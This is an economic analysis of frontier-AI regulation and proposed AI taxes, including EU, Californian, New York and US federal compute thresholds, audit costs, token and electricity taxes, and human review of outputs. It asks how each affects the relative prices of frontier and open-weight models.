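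The European threshold is 10^25 training operations and the usual American one is 10^26. If an Nvidia Hopper chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching these thresholds costs about $14 million and $140 million. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times the number of parameters it uses per token times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one.

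### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes basic duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also place a model in this group on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

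Developers must meet these duties for each model, however many tokens customers buy. Their costs are staff time, testing and legal advice, and the Act doesn't charge them a fee to fund the regulator.

A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide technical documentation or information for firms that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends once the model is classed as a systemic risk, so releasing a frontier model openly does not exempt its developer.

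Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that a developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that set conditions on users above a certain size. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify, because it requires larger hosts to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A developer that starts charging hosts to pay for compliance could therefore lose the exemption and have more rules to comply with.

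Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, that threshold would be about $4 million of chip rental at the rates above. Hardly any of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face can have cost that much, so the fee of $10,000 per derivative considered earlier is far from current European practice.

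### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, count as large. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, each large developer must publish a company-wide plan to identify and reduce catastrophic risks, defined in the law as those that could cause more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to report on each new model and any serious incidents. SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, but it imposes no fee and requires no outside audit.

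New York's RAISE Act, as amended, sets the same two thresholds and imposes similar duties. It also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and contribute to its running costs. This is one of the few fees in AI safety law, and developers owe it per company, not per model. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million a year.

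### The federal bills

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, considers its transparency rules similar to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A commentary, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, puts the thresholds at roughly 10^26 operations and $500 million of annual revenue. Developers above both would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to audit them every six months.

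Under the draft, all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, would have to publish reports on their models (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft's whistleblower protections would cover the whole industry, though a rule against punishing employees costs little to obey.

In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, again counting affiliates.

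| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A report on each new model, and serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also a public safety plan, a yearly audit of compliance with it, and registration for a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also a licensed auditor that reports at least every six months |

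The registration fee only has to cover the cost of running the register, so it would probably be small. The audits examine the developer's safety plan and how well the developer follows it. A developer with six frontier models would not necessarily need six audits, though an auditor would have more to check.

The July text treats open weights much like any other release. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, which covers publishing the weights. If a developer sells access to a frontier model and later releases its weights, the release counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new report.

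The effect on fine-tuning is less clear, because the compute count includes both the original training run and any later training. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations might therefore become a frontier developer itself. It would then owe a report on the new model, but not an audit unless it was also large. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the maximum penalty for missing a report is $1 million per violation per day for both a small developer and OpenAI. That risk alone could deter a small firm from modifying such a model.

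By early December, Congress had three stronger bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these. It relies on independent verification organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

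The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into development. The sponsors' announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) describes these as requirements for frontier AI but gives no compute or revenue threshold. Most of the requirements would start 18 months after the bill became law.

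Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the date on his news release as distributed by Targeted News Service. The Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so these developers may face some of the costs without any new law. Since at least September, Senate negotiators had been working on a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

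That September draft would have overridden state laws, and the Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Congress has resisted broad overrides of state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so a frontier developer could have duties under California, New York and federal law at once. A developer with no model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the two state laws or the July FRONTIER Act.

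### What the duties cost

None of these rules sets a price for an audit. The July FRONTIER Act leaves the price to the developer and the auditor, provided that payment doesn't depend on the result. The best-known official cost estimates come from Europe and cover only the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or borrowers. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting those rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, which it assumed was worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

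The table below compares the upper European figures and the illustrative $1 million audit with the annual revenue of three developers, counting one euro as one dollar. The first is Anthropic, with the annualised $65 billion given earlier. The second is a developer just above the FRONTIER Act's "large" threshold, with revenue of $50 million over three years, or about $16.7 million a year. The third is a start-up with $1 million a year.

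| Cost | Anthropic | Developer at the "large" threshold | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity check, €7,500 | 0.00001% | 0.04% | 0.75% |
| New quality management system, €330,000 | 0.0005% | 2% | 33% |
| Frontier audit, $1 million | 0.0015% | 6% | 100% |

The start-up would not need the audit under any of the American rules with a known revenue threshold. The developer in the middle column would need it only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and so qualified as large. At that minimum, a $1 million audit would be 0.3% of its average yearly AI spending.

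The cost of the audit is too small to matter to Anthropic. LawAI reports that the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal regulator. Even if ten frontier developers had to repay all of it equally, each would owe $10 million, which is 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue. A large internal compliance staff would cost more, but 200 people at $1 million each would still be only about 0.3% of revenue. If Anthropic raised its prices proportionally to cover all of that, a $10 model would cost $10.03.

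A frontier developer probably wouldn't raise its price at all, because these costs are fixed and the lump-sum argument applies. Frontier developers therefore bear the costs of present rules, as this view holds, but it doesn't follow that buyers move to cheap models. To raise the frontier model's relative price from 10 to 11, the rules would have to add 10% to its price. For Anthropic, that would take costs of about $6.5 billion a year that rise with sales.

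The developers' behaviour fits this. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits of the largest companies, the first time it has backed such a federal mandate. It openly argued for licensing powerful models as early as 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company that expected to lose many customers because of audits would have less reason to support them. But OpenAI may also expect audits to reassure customers or head off stricter rules, so we can infer little about the exact cost from its support.

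Delay could be much more expensive than an audit. Suppose a frontier model would earn $1 billion a month for a year before a successor replaced it. If approval under a licensing law took two months and the successor's release date didn't move, the developer would lose $2 billion, minus whatever customers spent on its older model in the meantime. Those customers would still be paying the old price for an older model while cheap models below the threshold kept improving, and some would find a cheap model good enough.

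The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could have this effect for longer. Suppose the best frontier model can do 20% of a firm's tasks that the best cheap model can't. If a limit lets the cheap model catch up on half of those tasks, the firm can move that half to it even if relative prices don't change. A rule that slows the progress of frontier models could shift more use to cheap models than all the audit fees. The size of the shift depends on whether developers of cheap models can keep improving them while frontier progress slows, since many of these developers learn from frontier models' outputs and published methods.

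### A cost that open models escape

Qiu and colleagues study a different incentive, which comes from exempting open models. A developer has a general-purpose model with performance α0 and decides how open to make it, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). A specialist firm then fine-tunes the model for its own field, which raises the model's performance to α1, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ, above which a model counts as open source, and the developer pays a penalty p if its model falls below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from.

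If ω is the model's openness and one unit of performance earns one unit of revenue, the developer's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p,

where the last term applies only if ω is below θ. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ. It gives up part of this by opening the model, but gains a smaller benefit to its reputation, ε. Documenting and releasing an open model costs α0ω, which is higher for better models. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and openness shifts that cost to the specialist. The specialist gains from openness because a more open model is cheaper to fine-tune.

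Developers of weak and strong models can respond to the same rule in opposite ways. Suppose ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01, as in Qiu and colleagues' paper, the threshold θ is 0.5, and closed-model revenue is split equally. A developer whose model starts at a performance of 0.1 makes 0.049 by keeping it closed, before any penalty, and 0.034 by opening it just enough to qualify. The developer will therefore open the model if the penalty is above 0.015. The specialist then raises performance from 0.1 to 0.29, and its own payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

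If the model's initial performance is 1, the developer makes 0.49 by keeping it closed and would lose money by opening it. The developer pays any penalty up to 0.49 and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher.

This example fixes the revenue split, but in the paper the two firms bargain over it, and the regulation changes the bargain. Qiu and colleagues find that some penalties leave both firms better off if the model starts out weak, because fine-tuning creates more revenue to share. They also find that some combinations of p and θ only destroy value, because the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. They warn that developers of strong models may treat the penalty as a business expense.

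This suggests that exempting open models does more to increase the supply of cheap models than to open up frontier ones. The paper's evidence on past releases fits this, since better-performing models have tended to have more closed components. But its economic model has only one developer and no rival for the specialist to choose, so it can't predict how market shares would change.

Its penalty also fits current law only loosely. Under the AI Act, an ordinary open model avoids some paperwork, so p is small, but an open model above 10^25 operations avoids none. How open a model must be also varies. Qiu and colleagues note that under Singapore's framework, an open-source model should come with everything needed to retrain it, including source code and data. Most developers that publish only weights would not meet that standard. The American rules with known thresholds don't cover cheap open-weight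 models because they are small, and cheap closed models of the same size are left out for the same reason.

### Open-weight models above the threshold

A compute threshold stops separating frontier models from cheap ones once the cheap ones cross it. This had already happened in Europe by 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reports that training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of that year, took about 3.3 × 10^24, or a third of the threshold, assuming six operations per parameter for each training token.

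Newer open-weight flagships are larger. Models like Kimi K3 usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If K3 used 60 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and about a seventh of the American one. If Moonshot tripled its flagship's training compute each year, the flagship would pass the American threshold of 10^26 in less than two years.

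The July FRONTIER Act would require the official in charge to review its thresholds at least every two years, and would let the official raise them but not lower them. The criteria include advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a cheap model could become as capable as today's frontier models while staying below 10^26, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. This would preserve the cheap models' advantage, and might widen it if each new model below the threshold could do more. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

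The revenue tests would treat open-weight developers with equally large models very differently. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba's income from online shops and cloud services would count towards Qwen's tier. An independent developer with the same model but little revenue might only have to file a report. OpenAI is among the largest developers, but its safety plan would not have to cover a small closed model such as Luna if that model stayed below 10^26 training operations.

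Frontier and open-weight developers in the same tier must undergo similar audits, so the rule acts as a flat fee for both. The fourth view therefore fits a market in which cheap models are also trained with little compute. As open-weight flagships cross the thresholds, the arguments about flat fees begin to apply to them, while small models remain exempt.

### Conditions that released weights cannot meet

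Licence conditions can also exclude a model, however much its developer is willing to pay. A regulator might approve a frontier model only if the developer monitors users for misuse, or can switch the model off in an emergency. A developer that sells access can do both, but one that has published the weights can't, because copies run on computers it doesn't control.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders and the MONITOR Act's approvals could create this problem without mentioning open weights. If regulators judged that a model was safe only with such controls, its developer could sell access but not release the weights, so hosts could no longer compete to sell it. Suppose hosts would have charged $1 per million tokens, but the developer, as the only seller, charges $3. A frontier model at $10 would then be 3.3 times the price of the cheap model instead of ten times, a bigger change than a $1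 charge on every million tokens would have caused.

Liability has a similar asymmetry. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Expected damages rise with use, so they resemble a per-unit charge. A closed developer that expects to pay 20 cents in damages per million tokens can add that to its price. A developer that releases an open-weight model under a permissive licence would face claims over use by people who never paid it, and has no price to raise. It could stop publishing weights, or release only models below the threshold.

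Foreign developers also complicate government testing. An American evaluator can work inside a company in San Francisco but would need permission to do so in Beijing or Hangzhou, where many open-weight models come from. If a Chinese developer refused, regulators could accept tests of the published weights, which anyone can download, or they could forbid American hosts from selling the model. That choice would affect frontier developers' market share far more than who paid for the tests.

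These cases depend on how capable the model is. A regulator has little reason to demand an emergency switch for a small model that summarises documents, and most use of cheap models would continue. The strongest open-weight models are the ones at risk, and they are also the closest substitutes for frontier models.

### Duties on the deployer

Some duties apply to the use of AI whether the system runs on a frontier model or a small open-weight one. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a system for screening loan applicants has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and check that it conforms to the rules. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses such as this one. The cost of compliance for these systems is close to a per-deployment fee. The American drafts differ here. The Great American AI Act leaves most deployers outside its direct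 scope, according to PYMNTS in *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

The Commission's 2021 estimates also included €5,000 to €8,000 a year for a person to oversee an average high-risk system. Adding the upper estimates for compliance and checking to the €8,000 gives about €22,500 in the first year. A lender that used 100 billion tokens a year would pay $1 million at $10 per million tokens, or $100,000 at $1. The duties would cost about the same with either model, so the lender would still save $900,000 on tokens by using the cheaper one, if it was good enough for the work.

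However, the duties may not cost exactly the same, because some open-source models are exempt. The developer of a closed model has to give deployers information about its capabilities and limits, while the developer of an exempt open model doesn't. A lender that builds on the open model may therefore have to run more tests to complete its documentation. In that case, the exemption moves part of the cost from the developer to the deployer. If the extra tests cost $30,000 a year and the price gap is $9 per million tokens, a deployer using less than about 3.3 billion tokens a year would save money by choosing the frontier model.

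## What the charge is counted on

The effect of a flat charge on the relative price of frontier and open-weight models depends mainly on the charge's base, the quantity a government counts to work out how much someone owes. People who expect flat charges to favour frontier models and people who expect no effect can both be right, because the first group usually has in mind a charge on each token and the second a fee on each model.

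The table below applies charges with different bases to a frontier model priced at $10 per million tokens and an open-weight model priced at $1. The assumption is that sellers add each tax in full to their prices but pay the per-model fee out of profit, in line with the lump-sum argument.

| Charge | Frontier price | Open-weight price | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $1 | 10 |
| $0.50 per million tokens | $10.50 | $1.50 | 7 |
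| 10% of the price | $11 | $1.10 | 10 |
| $1 million per model | $10 | $1 | 10 |
| 10% of computing costs, if these are $4 and $0.90 | $10.40 | $1.09 | 9.5 |
| 10% of computing costs, if these are $4 and $0.40 | $10.40 | $1.04 | 10 |

Only the tax on tokens changes the relative price of the two models much. A tax on computing works like a rise in chip rents, so it favours the frontier model slightly, and only if computing makes up a smaller share of that model's price than of the open-weight model's.

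The base also affects who pays. On OpenRouter, a tax on tokens would collect about three-quarters of its revenue from users of open-weight models. A percentage tax that raised the same amount would collect only about a quarter from them.

### Proposals to tax each token

The AI charges closest to Alchian and Allen's are taxes on use that politicians and executives proposed in 2026, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. In May the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, he would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices.

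That exemption reverses the effect. With a 50-cent charge, the frontier model would cost $10.50 and the open-weight model would still cost $1, so the relative price would rise from 10 to 10.5 instead of falling to 7. The exemption matters even more at the lower prices paid on OpenRouter in November, roughly 50 cents for closed models and 5 cents for open-weight ones. Taxing both kinds would bring these prices to $1 and 55 cents, lowering the ratio from 10 to 1.8, while taxing only the closed models would raise it to 20.

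Some open-weight models might still be taxed. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence and would presumably count as open source, but Kimi K3 might not, because its licence restricts large hosts. In that case, a host would owe the tax on K3 but not on GLM-5.3-Flash, and some buyers might switch to GLM-5.3-Flash.

Cuban expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would require 20,000 trillion taxed tokens a year. OpenRouter's traffic in late November ran at an annual rate of about 13,000 trillion tokens, and roughly three-quarters of it would have been exempt. Most of the revenue would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as chat subscriptions and companies that contract directly with developers.

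Other proposals are vaguer about the rate. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, suggested charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data". The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes a similar plan from Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, to charge a fraction of a cent per token. The fraction would have to be tiny, because even a hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens, which would raise the illustrative prices to $110 and $101.

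Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would tax the largest technology companies on AI use, measured by the data generated, and on digital advertising and excess profits (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

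A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 2,500 tokens of English text, so a million tokens would be about 400 units. At an invented rate of a tenth of a cent per unit, the tax would add 40 cents per million tokens to each model's price and lower the relative price to 7.4. If the tax covered only output, and one token in twenty was output, it would add 2 cents per million tokens of input and output combined, and the relative price would be 9.8. The tax on a one-megabyte picture would equal the tax on 250,000 tokens of text, however much computing the picture took. Since the tax applies only to the largest companies, smaller hosts of open-weight models might not owe it.

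### Token taxes that are percentages

Some token taxes are based on the tokens' value rather than their number. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, dates from August. Its official description begins "To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage" (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). But the tax would be a percentage of the tokens' fair market value, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

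Each year, a company would pay either 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is larger (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These are the starting rates, and both would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

If a company sells all its tokens at market prices, 3% of revenue is always more than 2% of token value. If both sellers paid, the illustrative prices would become $10.30 and $1.03, and the relative price would stay at 10. The token calculation would apply only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, perhaps because it gave many of them away. In an interview with the newsletter DealBook, quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the double calculation was a way to stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing the definition of a token.

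The bill treats open-weight models differently. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says the company deploying an open-weight model would pay the tax, and only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that replaced loan officers with AI would face the tax with either kind of model. If it used AI for a service it had never offered before, it could avoid the tax by choosing the open-weight model, and the relative price would be 10.3. The bill would therefore give open-weight models a slight advantage for some uses.

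Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also propose a percentage tax. In their example, a 10% tax on tokens that cost $1 comes to 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, which would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another and much of the use that deployers choose models for. It would also apply only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. If a frontier developer was above the threshold and a small host was below it, the developer's price would rise from $10 to $11 while the host's stayed at $1, so the relative price would rise from 10 to 11.

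Irwin and colleagues' proposal could turn into a flat charge where auditors cannot verify how many tokens a company has sold. The company would then pay a standard amount based on an average run of that type of model. Suppose the standard amount was 1 cent for both a 20-cent answer from a frontier model and a 2-cent answer from an open-weight one. The answers would then cost 21 and 3 cents, so the frontier answer would go from 10 times the price of the open-weight one to 7 times. Irwin and colleagues want a separate standard rate for each category of model, which would prevent this if the categories followed prices closely.

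Osmonbekov also mentions two simpler percentage taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay 10% on its token use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested 3% of revenue from the use of models. Neither tax would change relative prices if every seller paid it.

### Taxes on computing and electricity

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten possible taxes and fees on data centres alone, with bases that include electricity, water, emissions and gross receipts. Most of these would affect a model's price by raising the cost of running it.

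Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The tax would be 1.5 cents an hour, or less than 1% of the rent. It would add 3 cents to the price of a frontier model that uses $4 of computing per million tokens, and 0.7 cents to the price of an open-weight model that uses 90 cents of computing. The frontier model's price would fall from 10 times the open-weight model's to 9.96 times, a change hardly any buyer would notice.

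Leddy also describes a draft proposal from Senator Ron Wyden to tax the gross receipts of American data-centre operators. A host that rents chips would pay this tax through its rent, as a percentage of its computing costs. A frontier developer that owns its data centres would owe tax on the full $10, rather than on $4 of computing, if the government counted its token sales as receipts. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, the relative price would then stay at about 10. It would fall to 9.9 if both sellers paid tax only on computing.

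Irwin and colleagues accept that computing may be easier to audit than tokens but think it is a worse measure of how much work AI has displaced. They imagine a developer that halves the arithmetic operations needed to produce the same 1,000 tokens. Its tax on computing would halve, although the tokens were worth as much as before, while a tax on tokens would stay the same. So a tax on computing, unlike a tax on tokens, rewards efficient models, many of which are cheap.

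### Objections to counting tokens

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises four objections from Dave Friedman's detailed reply to Cuban. One is that a token is an accounting unit that each developer defines for itself. The developer writes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can change it to produce fewer of them.

A frontier developer could reduce a per-token tax by changing its tokenizer so that the same text takes fewer tokens. If a text of 1 million tokens becomes one of 800,000, the developer can raise its price from $10 to $12.50 per million tokens and still earn $10 from the text, but a tax of 50 cents per million tokens falls from 50 cents to 40 cents on that text. The host of an open-weight model can't do this as easily, because the model was trained on one tokenizer and would need further training to use another. In an article for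 *The American Prospect*, Casar suggested measuring computing power as well as tokens to prevent such tricks.

The number of tokens also depends on the language. According to the AI Daily Brief's account of Friedman's argument, the same text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less common languages. A Mandarin speaker would therefore pay more tax than an English speaker. This would affect the choice between models only if their tokenizers used different numbers of tokens for the same Mandarin text. If a Chinese open-weight model needed 1 million tokens for a text and an American frontier model needed 2 million, the tax would be 50 cents on the first and $1 on the second.

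Legislators would also have to decide which tokens to count. The Linux Foundation announced a Tokenomics Foundation in 2026 whose early tasks include defining input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. (Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes while working towards an answer, often hidden from the user.) Suppose cached input costs 5 cents per million tokens and output costs $1.40, the same ratio as on OpenRouter. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would multiply the price of cached input by 11 but raise the price of output by only 36%. Cuban hoped that the tax would encourage caching because caching saves energy, but a tax that counted cached tokens like any others would not reward it.

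A fixed rate also grows relative to prices as they fall. Fifty cents was 57% of the average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter in early January 2026 and 357% by late November. If the illustrative prices fell to $1 and 10 cents, the same tax would lower the relative price from 10 to 2.5 instead of 7. Friedman estimates that token prices fall about 200-fold a year. OpenRouter's average fell only about sixfold in 2026, perhaps because Friedman's figure is for a fixed level of performance and OpenRouter's is for whatever buyers chose. If legislators cut the rate in line with average prices, the tax would still be the same on both models at any one time, but its effect on the relative price would no longer grow each year.

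Frontier prices may not fall as fast as others. Fortune (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, of the US Federal Reserve, has asked whether customers will pay a premium for the most advanced models while prices for older ones fall towards the cost of running them. If the frontier model stayed at $10 per million tokens and the open-weight model fell to 10 cents, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would reduce the frontier model's price from 100 times the open-weight model's to 17.5 times.

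Friedman's last objection is that a tax on American providers subsidises foreign ones. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made the same complaint about Cuban's plan. An American buyer could get an open-weight model from a foreign host for $1 but would pay $10.50 for an American frontier model, the same prices as if open-weight models were exempt. Irwin and colleagues would avoid this by taxing tokens where customers use them, so a foreign host would owe tax on its American sales. But they have not settled how to tax companies that run models on their own machines.

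Deployers can run open-weight models in-house but not frontier models, which also limits how much a token tax can favour frontier models. Suppose a deployer pays a host $1 per million tokens for an open-weight model and could run it in-house for $1.30. If the tax raises the host's price to $1.50, the deployer saves money by switching. The frontier model then costs 8.1 times as much as running the open-weight model in-house, rather than 7 times as much as using the host.

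### The same taxes per completed task

These comparisons are per token, but a weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same task. In the table, the frontier model uses 1 million tokens per task, and the open-weight model uses 1, 3 or 8 million. The last column replaces the token tax with a charge of 50 cents per completed task.

| Open-weight tokens per task | Cost before tax, frontier and open-weight | With $0.50 per million tokens | With $0.50 per task |
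|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 and $1 (ratio 10) | $10.50 and $1.50 (7) | $10.50 and $1.50 (7) |
| 3 million | $10 and $3 (3.3) | $10.50 and $4.50 (2.3) | $10.50 and $3.50 (3) |
| 8 million | $10 and $8 (1.25) | $10.50 and $12 (0.88) | $10.50 and $8.50 (1.24) |

The token tax reduces the ratio by 30% in every row, because using more tokens raises the price and the tax in the same proportion. The rows differ in how close the two models' prices were before the tax. In the bottom row, the open-weight model was slightly cheaper, and the tax makes it more expensive. A 10% tax on price would leave all three ratios unchanged.

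A charge per task has a weaker effect than a charge per token when the cheap model needs many tokens, because the extra tokens don't add to the charge. It would be very hard to collect, though, because a regulator would have to define a task, and a company could describe the same afternoon's work as one task or fifty.

Frontier models can also use more tokens than cheap ones if they reason at greater length. Suppose a task took 3 million tokens on the frontier model and 1 million on the open-weight model. It would cost $30 on the frontier model and $1 on the open-weight model before the tax, and $31.50 and $1.50 after it. The tax would be three times as high on the frontier model, but that model would go from costing 30 times as much as the open-weight one to costing 21 times as much.

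### The quality of new models

Taxes can also change which models developers build. Barzel's point about untaxed quality applies to sellers as well as buyers, because a per-unit tax gives sellers a reason to put more quality into each unit. In the 1980s, the economists John Kay and Michael Keen examined the opposite effect of a percentage tax, which discourages improvements because it takes part of whatever buyers pay for better quality.

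Suppose a developer can improve its frontier model in a way that costs an extra $1 per million tokens to run. With a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, buyers have to pay $1 more to cover that cost. With a 10% tax, they have to pay $1.10 more. If they value the improvement at $1.05, it is worth making under the per-unit tax but not under the percentage tax.

Developers of cheap models could also respond to a token tax by redesigning their models to use fewer tokens, which would undo part of the tax's effect on relative prices. For example, a new version of an open-weight model might do a task in half as many tokens, with each token costing 2.2 times as much. If the task takes the old version a million tokens and costs $1, it would cost $1.10 with the new version, so nobody would want to switch. With a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the task would cost $1.50 with the old version and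 $1.35 with the new one. If buyers then switched, a frontier model that charges $10.50 for the task, including the tax, would cost 7.8 times as much as its cheap rival, rather than 7 times.

### When a person has to check every output

Some compliance costs apply to every answer a model gives. Suppose the law requires a person to check each letter that an AI system writes to someone claiming a benefit. A letter takes 20,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents from the frontier model or 2 cents from the open-weight one. A reviewer who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes on each letter, adding $2. The letter now costs $2.20 with the frontier model or $2.02 with the open-weight one, so the frontier model goes from 10 times the price of the open-weight one to about 1.09 times. A token tax would have to be $100 per million tokens to have the same effect.

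The cost of having someone read each letter is the closest match to Alchian and Allen's shipping charge. The deployer bears the same cost per letter whichever model wrote it, so it doesn't matter how much of a charge the models' sellers would pass on. The deployer cannot avoid the cost by using a different tokenizer or running the weights on its own server, because someone still has to read the letter.

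Once review costs this much, a small advantage in quality can outweigh a large difference in token prices. Suppose that whenever the reviewer rejects a letter, the model writes a new one and the reviewer checks it. The average cost of an acceptable letter is then the cost of writing and checking one letter divided by the proportion that pass. If 90% of the open-weight model's letters pass, the frontier model is cheaper overall once slightly more than 98% of its letters pass. If checking were free, the frontier model's letters would have to pass ten times as often for it to be cheaper.

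Review time may also differ between models, as the next table shows. The last two rows assume the reviewer checks only a sample of letters.

| Review | Cost per letter, frontier and open-weight | Relative price |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for each model | $2.20 and $2.02 | 1.09 |
| Open-weight letters take 4.5 minutes | $2.20 and $3.02 | 0.73 |
| Frontier letters take 4.5 minutes | $3.20 and $2.02 | 1.58 |
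| One letter in 20 from each model | $0.30 and $0.12 | 2.5 |
| One frontier letter in 20, one open-weight letter in 10 | $0.30 and $0.22 | 1.36 |

If the open-weight model's letters took 16 seconds longer to check, its price advantage would disappear. They might well take longer if they contain more mistakes, but the frontier model's letters could take longer if they are more elaborate or their mistakes are harder to spot. By the tH/tL rule, review would raise the frontier model's relative price only if its letters took more than ten times as long to check as the open-weight model's, for example over 30 minutes compared with three.

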